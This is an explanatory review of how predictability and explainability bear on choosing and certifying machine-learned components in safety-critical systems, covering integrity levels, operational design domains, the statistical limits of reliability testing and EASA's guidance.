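# Predictability and explainability as criteria for choosing AI components in safety-critical systems

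## What do predictability and explainability mean for a component in a safety-critical system?

Engineers weigh predictability and explainability when they decide whether a component that learned its behaviour from data may do a safety-related job. Predictability is how well one can say in advance where the component will behave acceptably and where it will not. Explainability is how well people can obtain a true and usable account of why it behaves as it does. The two are often discussed together. NASA slides from 2021 on the challenges that European aviation regulators saw in machine learning list "lack of predictability and explainability" as a single item. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study of military AI for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, says that AI should do what people expect of it, and for intelligible reasons.

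### Systems, components and the people who choose them

A system is safety-critical if its failure or malfunction can harm its users, the public or the environment. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives anti-lock brakes, ventilators, train protection and reactor shutdown systems as examples. None of these is perfectly safe, so engineers assess risk, which combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. They consider a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. For example, the tolerated level for a passenger aircraft differs from that for the same aircraft in military service. For commercial jets, the fatality risk in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

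Designers divide the tolerated risk among the parts of a system and give each part a target. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes several levels of parts in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. A system consists of subsystems, and a subsystem that uses machine learning contains at least one "AI/ML constituent", which is the trained model together with the ordinary code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. In a car, the subsystem might be emergency braking and the constituent a pedestrian detector, which consists of code that crops camera images, a neural network, and code that turns the network's numbers into positions on the road. This detector is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules.

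Several parties influence the choice of component. For industrial plant, the general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, divides a safety function's life into 16 phases, and ABB, a maker of industrial equipment, describes who does what in them. The plant's operator decides in phases 1 to 5 how dependable the function must be. An engineering firm or supplier then designs it and provides the data on its dependability, and the operator tests and maintains it from phase 14 onward. The choice of component therefore falls mostly to design engineers in the middle phases, who work to the operator's target. They have good reason to choose early, since errors found late in a design cost far more to fix.

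In many fields the chosen component must also pass certification, in which an authority examines the evidence for a product and decides whether it meets the applicable requirements. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) describes how widely practice varies. Nuclear engineers estimate the probability of failure before a plant runs, whereas drug developers put forward many candidates and expect most of them to fail. Lohn also considers whether authorities could license a learned component as they license a driver, by examination and supervised hours, and concludes that software rules fit better for now. Human drivers differ from one another, which gives some protection against all of them failing in the same way. Copies of one network share every flaw, but because they are identical, it is also worthwhile to test a single copy in great depth.

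### Integrity levels and operating conditions

IEC 61508 grades how dependable a safety function must be by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The standard has one scale for functions in constant or frequent use and another for functions, such as emergency shutdown, that act only when something goes wrong. The bands below come from Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*, an overview for practising engineers.

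| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, constant use | Probability of failing when needed, occasional use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

A function in constant use may fail dangerously about once in 100,000 hours (eleven years) at SIL 1, but no more than once in 100 million hours (more than eleven thousand years) at SIL 4. According to the National Academies, traffic lights at a junction could need SIL 1, and an airliner's electronic flight controls could need SIL 4.

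The car industry uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A, at roughly 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, to D, at roughly 10⁻⁸. Engineers assign them by judging how severe an injury would be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. Aviation uses the reverse order, from level A for the most critical functions, at about 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, through D, at about 10⁻³, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety.

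These rates make most sense for hardware, which wears out at random. The aviation software standard DO-178C says the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way", so for software the level mainly determines how rigorously developers must specify, review and test it. Individual components also don't have to reach the rate required of the whole function. Lohn notes that two sufficiently independent components built to ASIL B can together serve an ASIL D function.

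Every such figure also assumes certain conditions of use. For a learned component, engineers define these in an operational design domain (ODD), which describes the conditions in which the component is meant to work. EASA expects the ODD to list the operating parameters, the range and distribution of each, and any dependencies between them. For a camera that helps a pilot find the runway, the parameters might include time of day, visibility and angle of approach. If the list is incomplete, the component may meet what EASA calls a "novelty", a case that falls inside the ODD as written but would have fallen outside it if engineers had included another parameter. For example, snow covering the runway markings would be a novelty if the ODD had no parameter for snow.

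An assurance case, which many industries call a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The people who prepare it identify the hazards, show what guards against each, and argue that the remaining risk is tolerable. The argument holds only for conditions similar to those the designers considered.

### How a neural network gets its behaviour

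A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, often millions or billions. To make a pedestrian detector, developers collect N images x_i and label each one with the correct answer y_i. They also choose a loss function ℓ, which measures how far the network's output for an image is from the label. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters θ in small steps to reduce the average loss (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i), where f_θ is the network. Developers then usually freeze θ and install the result. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so colleagues have no rule to review, as they would for a conventional braking system, whose programmer decides in advance how the car will respond to each combination of speed and radar reading. Training rarely brings the loss to zero, and even zero loss would not guarantee correct outputs for images outside the training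 set. Inspecting the parameters doesn't solve this problem, because nobody knows how to find the gaps in what millions of numbers encode.

### What predictability is and is not

EASA's glossary defines predictability as the degree to which someone can make a correct quantitative forecast of a system's state. Engineers usually need less than that. With a pedestrian detector, for example, they need to know whether it will find the pedestrian, but not every number it will output. In line with this, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate "validity indicators", which are measurable outcomes such as performance or safety.

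An illustration in the paper shows how predictability differs from accuracy, the share of a component's outputs that are correct. It compares six imaginary self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One does worse as the road gets more winding and another as the fog thickens, while the failures of the last two follow no obvious pattern. A passenger could look at the route and the weather and know whether to set off with only some of these systems. A yes-or-no detector that was always wrong would have an accuracy of zero but be perfectly predictable, and reversing its output would make it useful.

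Reliability is the probability that an item will do its job without failing for a given time under given conditions. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022), a glossary based on the concerns of an international panel of experts, distinguishes reliability from predictability because failures can themselves be predictable. A detector that fails in every thick fog is unreliable in fog, but its designers can keep it from being used there. Another detector might fail once in ten thousand hours for no identifiable reason, and its designers could not predict the next failure despite its good record. The glossary also describes predictability as how accurately a system carries out its task, which again blurs the distinction between predictability and accuracy.

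Determinism is a narrower idea. A system is deterministic if identical inputs always produce identical outputs, and a network with frozen parameters normally meets this condition. This is of limited help, because a camera hardly ever records a scene exactly the same way twice, and determinism does not guarantee that slightly different inputs produce similar outputs. Researchers have made AlexNet, an image network from 2012, label a photograph of a school bus an ostrich by changing the photograph by amounts invisible to the eye. The network would give that altered photograph the same wrong label every time. A sensor with random noise of known spread is not deterministic, but engineers can predict its errors well enough for most purposes.

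### What explainability is and is not

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, at a suitable level of detail and at a suitable time. The suitable detail and timing depend on who needs the explanation. EASA identifies four such groups: developers, certifying authorities, operating staff such as pilots and air traffic controllers, and the investigators and maintenance staff who later look into what happened. Developers and investigators want a detailed view of the inner workings, while a controller with an aircraft on approach wants a shorter explanation.

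A model is interpretable if its structure is simple enough for a person to follow directly, as with a short list of rules. Explainability is broader, since an opaque model may still come with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training to account for the model's output. Such an explanation can sound sensible but be wrong about the model. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what the model actually computes. This problem is especially serious for language models, because they can produce humanlike explanations that do not describe their own workings.

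Transparency is the term with the least settled usage. Doyle and colleagues found writers using it interchangeably with explainability and interpretability. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a policy paper on military AI, uses it as an umbrella term for explainability, predictability and reliability, whereas the international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), gives each of those terms its own heading. The most useful sense for an engineer is openness, meaning how much a supplier discloses about a component's data, design and test results. A supplier could be entirely open in this sense, publishing every parameter of a network, without anyone being able to explain why the network missed a pedestrian.

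### How the two properties come apart

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the example of a delivery robot that fails to deliver its parcel to show how explainability and predictability differ in timing. Explainability concerns why the robot failed, which is asked afterwards, while predictability concerns whether anyone could have known beforehand that it would fail. Answering one question may not answer the other.

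A short decision tree is both predictable and explainable. Suppose a controller on a factory press checks whether the guard is open, whether a light beam is broken and whether the operator has both hands on the buttons. Three yes-or-no questions give at most eight routes through the tree, so an engineer can check them all before the press runs. The route taken also explains the controller's decision.

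The imaginary car does worse as fog thickens. If its developers have tested it in many densities of fog and plotted the results, they know when to hand control to something else, even though they may have no idea what its network computes. The car is predictable but opaque, and the plot gives them much of what they need to use it safely.

A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, shows the reverse combination: it is explainable but hard to predict. Its equations of motion follow from Newton's laws and fit on a page, so in one sense it is fully explained. When it swings widely, though, a small error δ₀ in the measured starting position grows roughly as δ₀e^(λt), where t is time and λ is a constant that describes how quickly nearby motions diverge. If Δ is the largest error that a forecast can tolerate, the forecast lasts for about (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀). Measuring the start ten times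 more precisely adds only (ln 10)/λ to that time, however good the measurement already was. Weather and water forecasts have the same limit, and the National Academies' *Predictability Science* ties one kind of predictability to this sensitivity to initial conditions. Readable control software can also be hard to predict if it controls such a process. But predictability depends on what one wants to predict. The tip of the lower rod always stays within a circle whose radius is the combined length of the two rods, so an engineer who only wants to keep people from being hit can fence off that area without forecasting the motion.

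A large network is neither predictable nor explainable if nobody has measured how its failures vary with fog or any other condition, and its developers cannot explain its outputs by reading its parameters. If they trained it on images that somebody else collected for another purpose, it is hard to tell even which conditions the data cover.

### Choosing by predictability or explainability

An engineer can use predictability or explainability to choose between components in two ways. The simpler is to set a minimum and reject every candidate below it, however well it performs otherwise. Holland Michel asks what minimum is appropriate for a given use and how anyone can be assured that a system meets it. The other way is to trade the property off against others. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends this approach, proposing to judge each system together with the model that forecasts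 its successes and to look for the pair that best balances performance and predictability. The paper also argues that predictability should come before performance. This goes further than preferring the more predictable of two otherwise equal systems, and its merit depends on how much performance one has to give up.

An invented example shows how trading accuracy for predictability might work. Detector X misses 10 pedestrians in 10,000, with no pattern to the misses. Detector Y misses 50, but 48 of them are in heavy rain at dusk. On accuracy alone, X is clearly better. But if the car can recognise heavy rain at dusk without relying on the detector, and slow to a crawl, Y leaves only 2 misses at normal speed. X leaves 10, or slightly fewer if the car slows down for X as well. Somebody has to decide whether this improvement justifies slower journeys on wet evenings. The decision also depends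 on whether Y's misses follow the same pattern outside the test set, and whether both detectors were tested under the same conditions.

A minimum is harder to calculate for explainability, because an explanation can prevent an accident only if a person acts on it. A brief message that helps a controller during an approach may be useless to an investigator a month later, so an engineer who sets a minimum has to specify who needs to understand the explanation.

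## Why does the unpredictability of learned components complicate certification?

Authorities developed their methods for certifying software when people wrote all of it by hand. Under these methods, developers write down what a program should do and then show, piece by piece, that the code does this and nothing else, but they rarely measure how predictable the program is. A learned component lacks most of this written material, so its developers have to rely much more on testing, and no practical amount of testing can show failure rates as low as the most critical functions require.

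### What conventional certification assumes

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide the conventional process into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment and state what the system must do there. They analyse the hazards, derive safety requirements and check that these deal with every hazard. Then they specify how the system will work, build it, verify that it meets the specification and assemble an assurance case. Verification consists mostly of code reviews, automated code analysis and tests. These methods are slow and costly, but Bloomfield and Rushby report that accidents of modern aircraft have come from poor requirements and never from a failure of verification. Before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. Learned components cause trouble mainly in specification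 and verification, so they weaken verification, which has the best record of these steps.

In aviation, developers who follow DO-178C break a system's requirements down into software requirements, and these into requirements detailed enough to code from. They keep records that link every piece of code to a requirement and every requirement to tests, and they measure how much of the code the tests exercise. For the most critical software they use modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program lets a pilot reverse the engines' thrust only if the left wheels are on the ground, the right wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough: one in which all three conditions hold, and one for each condition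 in which only that condition fails. If no test reaches some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

IEC 61508 has tables from which engineers choose measures for each stage of development, with stricter choices at higher SILs. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that engineers apply the standard's target failure probabilities only to random hardware faults. Every software fault counts as systematic, meaning it comes from a design mistake and will cause a failure whenever the same circumstances arise. Careful work is supposed to keep such mistakes acceptably rare, but the standard has no measure of how well each technique achieves this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard does highly recommend probabilistic testing for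 validating software at SIL 4, but elsewhere acknowledges that it is difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

### Where a neural network breaks the assumptions

Both standards assume that people can write down the requirements, trace the code to them, cover the code with tests, and trace any failure back to a design fault. A neural network such as a pedestrian detector makes all four difficult.

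A team can require a pedestrian detector to find every pedestrian within 50 metres, but only the labelled images show what counts as a pedestrian. The National Academies observe that data therefore specify how a learned component should function, and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. If an annotator draws a box in the wrong place, the specification contains an error. For inputs outside the data, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which training doesn't guarantee. Under this assumption, an image that lies between two training images should produce a response between their labels.

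The code that runs a neural network can be traced to a requirement to multiply and add certain numbers, but this is of little use because the network's behaviour comes from those numbers, its parameters. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a change from deducing rules to inferring them from examples. No requirement corresponds to any single parameter, and changing one parameter may affect how the network responds to cyclists, shadows and pedestrians all at once. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes a newer proposal from the US Federal Aviation Administration, under which any part of an implementation that the intended behaviour does not require must have no unacceptable effect on safety. The same difficulty arises here, because nobody can say which parts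 of a large network those are.

Code coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network but provides almost no useful information. A simple network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, with few branches, so a single photograph of an empty road may exercise nearly all of its code. Different images switch on different combinations of the network's units. A network with 1,000 units that can each be on or off has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰¹, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the train maker Alstom, that a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety also describes code coverage as inapplicable to AI.

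When the detector misses a pedestrian, the code may contain no mistake. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three origins of a trained model's errors. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the right function, the training data are only a sample of the possible inputs, and the training algorithm may not find the best available solution. None of these is a design fault in the usual sense. Developers can add pictures of the missed case and retrain the network, but this may change parameters throughout the network, so the earlier test results no longer strictly apply.

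In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) propose treating these errors as random failures. Engineers would reserve for them part of the rate of dangerous random failures that the SIL allows. Braband and Schäbe contrast this with ordinary software, which engineers regard as deterministic, but a frozen network is normally deterministic too. In both cases, the sequence of inputs varies unpredictably. The more important difference is that engineers have an accepted argument that careful development makes faults in hand-written code negligible, but no comparable argument for training. IEC 61508 reflects some of this distrust by listing AI as not recommended at SIL 2 to 4, though Braband and Schäbe read that entry as covering AI that corrects faults in a control system, rather than AI that performs the control function itself.

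### Why a network's failures are hard to foresee

Small changes to an input can change the output, as when AlexNet labelled a slightly altered image of a school bus an ostrich. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues show a similar attack on a network that classifies railway signals. Researchers have also fooled vision systems with stickers on real objects, so an attacker doesn't need access to the image file. The National Academies found that accuracy under attack on RobustBench, a public benchmark of resistance to such attacks, had not risen much above 70%.

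Learned components can fail even without an attacker when conditions in use differ from those in the training data, a problem called distribution shift. The National Academies give the example of a robot that becomes drastically less successful at grasping objects when the scene or the shape of its gripper changes. Sometimes the network has also learned the wrong cue. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence for bears, and a test set in which only bears stand in snow would never reveal this. Engineers can design a component to stop working outside its operational design domain (ODD), but if it relies on another learned component to recognise conditions such as fog, that component will also make mistakes.

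Retrained copies of a network can score alike in tests and still behave differently in use. Researchers call this underspecification, because the data and the test score do not determine which of many possible networks the training will produce. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues (2020) trained several copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the random numbers used during training. The copies performed almost equally well on the standard test, but their results varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, so nobody could have identified the better copies from the standard test alone.

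A network can also be wrong with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated images that people cannot recognise as anything, including some that look like television static. Leading networks labelled them as familiar objects, such as a lion, with more than 99% confidence. This happens partly because a classifier learns only the features it needs to separate the classes in its training data. As the National Academies explain, if a new kind of object differs from the familiar ones only in a feature that never varied during training, the network cannot detect that it is new. This matters for safety because many designs use low confidence as the signal to slow down or call for help.

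Finally, training a network twice in the same way can produce different results. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that accuracy differed by up to 2.9% between training runs that were identical down to the random numbers. One reason is that parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes how they round the result. A developer may therefore be unable to reproduce a certified component by repeating its training. Keeping a copy of the approved parameters solves this problem until the network has to be retrained.

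### How much testing would be enough?

If developers cannot argue from a component's design that it is safe, they can still run it and count its failures. Suppose it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is then e^(−λn), which is below 5% if λ is higher than (ln 20)/n, or about 3/n. A run of n hours without a failure therefore gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one failure in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure.

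| Failure rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (upper limit of SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (upper limit of SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ (upper limit of SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (most critical aircraft functions) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

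One failure during the test raises the last requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. The calculation also assumes that the component doesn't change during the test, that the test conditions match real operating conditions, and that somebody notices every failure.

Two papers from 1993 applied this arithmetic to software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until one failure is expected would take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They then examined ways to avoid such long tests. One is to plot how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, then extend the curve. For one program whose failures other researchers had recorded, the curve implied that programmers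 would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last alone would take some 340,000 years of testing to appear.

Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, this gives roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. But without independence, the system's probability of failing in an hour could be as high as about 10⁻². In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Measuring how often versions fail together takes as long as testing the whole system. The same objection applies to combining several neural networks, perhaps more strongly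 if they learned from the same images and so share the gaps in that data.

Butler and Finelli found one exception. Testing takes far less time if a system rarely receives inputs in use but engineers can test it quickly. This exception applies to functions that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown. To show a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, the upper limit of SIL 4 for such functions, engineers need about 30,000 demands without a failure. They might run these in a simulator, if the simulated emergencies resemble real ones. The exception does not apply to flight controls that process ten or more inputs every second.

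Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method, Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. An observer who starts out knowing nothing and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. So after 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. An observer who wants the median time to the next failure to be a million hours, but is only willing to test for a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million-hour median before testing starts.

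Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method existed for validating ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on complex software. They did not consider the strict requirements unreasonable, since even at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They also found other kinds of evidence insufficient. For example, if a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. Mechanical engineers can build a part to withstand far more stress than it will meet, but software has no equivalent because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress.

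These arguments also apply to hand-written software, which airliners already use. Authorities accept that software largely because of how developers wrote and checked it, without measuring its failure rate directly. Learned components are harder to certify because much of that evidence is missing, and testing would have to make up for it, which it could not do even for conventional programs.

### What prior evidence can add

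The most developed reply to the 1993 papers is conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people can justify one, and if a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the choice of prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask an assessor to state only part of a prior. For a self-driving car, the assessor might state a lower limit on any vehicle's failure rate, due to hazards such as a burst tyre, and a probability θ that the car's failure rate is no greater than ε, the developers' engineering goal. Many priors fit these statements, and the method reports the least favourable result that any of them gives.

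For a test without failures, the method's guaranteed confidence that the rate is below some limit p, with p greater than ε, is approximately

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Suppose the engineering goal is a hundred times stricter than the limit, and the assessor wants to be 95% confident. If θ is 0.5, the car needs about 3/p hours of clean running, the same as in the simple calculation. If θ is 0.9, it needs only about 0.75/p, but for a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour this is still 750 million hours, or 86,000 years. If θ is 0.1, the requirement rises to 5.2/p. The method saves a good deal of testing when the assessor already has strong evidence, and it can make an impractical test practical at moderate failure rates, but it cannot replace that evidence. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify.

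The lower limit on the failure rate matters once a failure has occurred. Without it, the least favourable prior would include the possibility that a good vehicle never fails. A single failure would then rule out the good case, and the guaranteed confidence would drop to zero however many failure-free hours followed.

Zhao and colleagues suggest looking for strong prior evidence mainly in a vehicle's simpler safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, since engineers may be able to build these without machine learning and verify them by conventional methods. Simulations and the record of similar systems can also contribute. Relying on simpler subsystems leads towards the guarded designs that Bloomfield and Rushby favour, and much of the confidence then comes from parts other than the learned component.

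The operating records must also come from the same software and conditions that the claim covers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software, which is a problem for developers who update their networks every few weeks. Moving a system to a new environment causes a similar problem. Assessors often either count all the experience from the old environment or discard it, and *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes giving it partial weight instead. Other researchers no longer assume one failure rate for all conditions and, as in *CUBICS* (2026), use separate failure probabilities for different situations.

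Incomplete logs can mislead an assessor. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to let a self-driving car continue or to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. If the log records that a failure occurred but not which kind, an assessor who tries to allow for this cautiously may still reach a dangerously optimistic result. Classifying the failures is difficult because, after the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Analysts must reconstruct it with a model, which may be wrong. The calculation also treats successive decisions as independent, although decisions made a fraction of a second apart usually concern the same scene.

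### Accuracy per image and failures per hour on the railways

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare the accuracy of learned models with the hazard rates that railway standards tolerate. A SIL 4 function, such as the interlocking that prevents conflicting train movements, may have a hazard rate of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour. They say that developers of AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy and that this falls short of what SILs require. For functions that act on demand, Adler and Klaes compare a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per demand at SIL 4 with a misclassification rate of 10⁻¹ to 10⁻³ for common tasks. These two rates are comparable only if each demand consists of one classification and every wrong answer is a dangerous failure.

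The railway comparison mixes units, because accuracy is measured per image and a hazard rate is measured in dangerous failures per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and a system with 99% accuracy would get 360 of them wrong. If each error were an independent dangerous failure, a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour would allow only about 3 errors in 10¹³ images. In 1993, Butler and Finelli used the same method to convert a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, at ten inputs a second, to 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

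But most errors are not dangerous failures. If the track is nearly always clear, most of the 360 errors will be false alarms, which would make the train useless without necessarily making it unsafe. For missed obstacles, a more sensible estimate is

dangerous failures per hour = r × m × b,

where r is how often the train meets an obstacle, m is the probability that the detector misses it for as long as braking would still help, and b is the probability that nothing else prevents the accident. Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, the detector misses 1% of them, and there is no other protection. The result is 10⁻⁶ per hour, on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. To get down to 10⁻⁸, the detector could miss only one obstacle in 10,000.

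The accuracy per image does not determine m. If an obstacle is in view for three seconds, the camera takes 30 images of it. With a 1% chance of missing it in each image, the chance of missing it in all 30 is 10⁻⁶⁰ if the errors are independent, and 1% if they always occur together. The true figure depends on why the detector fails. Random noise in the camera might affect one image and not the next, whereas the network may miss a fallen tree of an unfamiliar shape in every image. Accuracy figures alone therefore cannot establish that present models are not dependable enough for SIL 4, though Lefebvre Renard and colleagues may well be right that they are not.

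### The seven challenges of 2021

Delseny and colleagues wrote their white paper for DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme on dependable and explainable learning. The group included engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway operator SNCF. They covered only models that learn from labelled data and no longer change once in service, which they considered a reasonable first step towards certification. Their paper lists seven main challenges, some of which have changed since then.

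| Challenge | What is difficult | Developments since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic assessment | Estimating how likely the component is to fail | Bayesian methods can now deal with incomplete failure records and changes of environment, but still need much evidence |
| Resilience | Continuing to operate after an error or fault | Technical guidance from 2024 recommends protective architectures and runtime monitors |
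| Specifiability | Describing the task correctly and completely in requirements | A 2025 German specification sets out steps for defining a railway ODD |
| Data quality and representativeness | Obtaining data that are free of defects and match the conditions of use | EASA's 2024 paper asks for the range and distribution of each operating parameter, but rare railway situations remain hard to record |
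| Explainability | Making the model's behaviour understandable to people | Software packages make many methods easier to use, but Lefebvre Renard and colleagues fully trust only models that are interpretable by design |
| Robustness | Responding alike to similar inputs and coping with abnormal ones | Networks with built-in limits on how sharply their outputs can change show promise |
| Verifiability | Showing that the component meets its requirements | Methods of formal proof still do not scale to large networks, according to the National Academies |

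Engineers have probably made the most progress on specifiability, because they have found that they can describe the conditions in which a component works without defining a pedestrian. They have made the least progress on verifiability for the large vision networks that developers most want to use. New AI-specific rules address several of the other challenges, but railway practice has changed little so far. According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, the industry still uses AI only for applications that are not safety-critical.

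## What do regulators and standards ask for?

Little binding law specifies how predictable or explainable a learned component must be. Most of the detailed demands are in guidance, proposals and voluntary standards, although a regulator can make guidance binding for a particular product. The demands are broadly similar. Developers should show that a component performs acceptably throughout its stated operating conditions, and give each group of people explanations that suit their work. The developer usually proposes how good the performance and explanations must be, and the authority accepts or rejects the proposal.

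### What EASA asks about predictability

The European aviation regulator, EASA, has published the most detailed demands. It wrote its 2024 concept paper as guidance, to show developers what it was likely to expect before formal rules existed. EASA can impose such guidance on a project through a special condition, a requirement it adds when existing rules don't cover a novel feature. It issued one, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after receiving a proposal to build a neural network into an aircraft system. The condition requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in the first concept paper, from 2021. EASA considered it necessary because its specifications for small aeroplanes didn't adequately cover explainability or ethics.

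The 2024 paper has no objective called predictability. The nearest equivalent is "learning assurance", the planned work developers do to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Under the paper, developers should define the ODD, show that their data represent it, and verify that the trained model gives stable responses throughout it, including in rare combinations of conditions. They should also test the model with inputs from outside the ODD and inputs designed to fool it.

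EASA suggests checking coverage by dividing the ODD into small boxes and examining the data and the model's stability in each, as *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes. This works well for a few parameters, but ten parameters with ten ranges each produce 10 billion boxes, most of which would contain no test data.

EASA also asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in operation. A bound guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that this gap is smaller than some figure. EASA gives an example from statistical learning theory:

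gap < √{[d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N},

where N is the number of training examples and d, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the chosen type of model is. If d is one million, which is modest for a neural network, keeping the gap below one percentage point takes about 124 billion labelled images. EASA accepts that such bounds are often useless for large networks, and suggests a large separate test set in the meantime. The number of test images needed does not depend on the size of the network. By a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 independent test images are enough to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. But one percentage point is enormous next to the failure rates that critical functions require, and both calculations assume that the images met in service resemble the data.

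*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set covers every possible input. This is a strict reading of the objectives. EASA expects formal proof to help with robustness, but notes that current methods seem able to evaluate a network only around particular inputs.

The paper does not state how small the gap must be. Applicants set their own acceptable levels for error, robustness and stability, depending on the use. EASA advises that developers may choose a simpler model that fits the data less closely, provided it still meets the performance requirements, because simpler models are usually easier to train and explain and may generalise better.

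### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA lists 19 explainability objectives. Nine concern developers, certifying authorities and investigators, and ten concern the people who use the system in operation.

The applicant should identify which engineers and investigators need explanations, what they need them for and which methods will supply them. The explanations should clarify how inputs lead to outputs, reveal any remaining bias and help show that the model has no unintended behaviour. They can cover the whole model or a single output. EASA mentions several techniques, such as maps that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an output, but only as examples.

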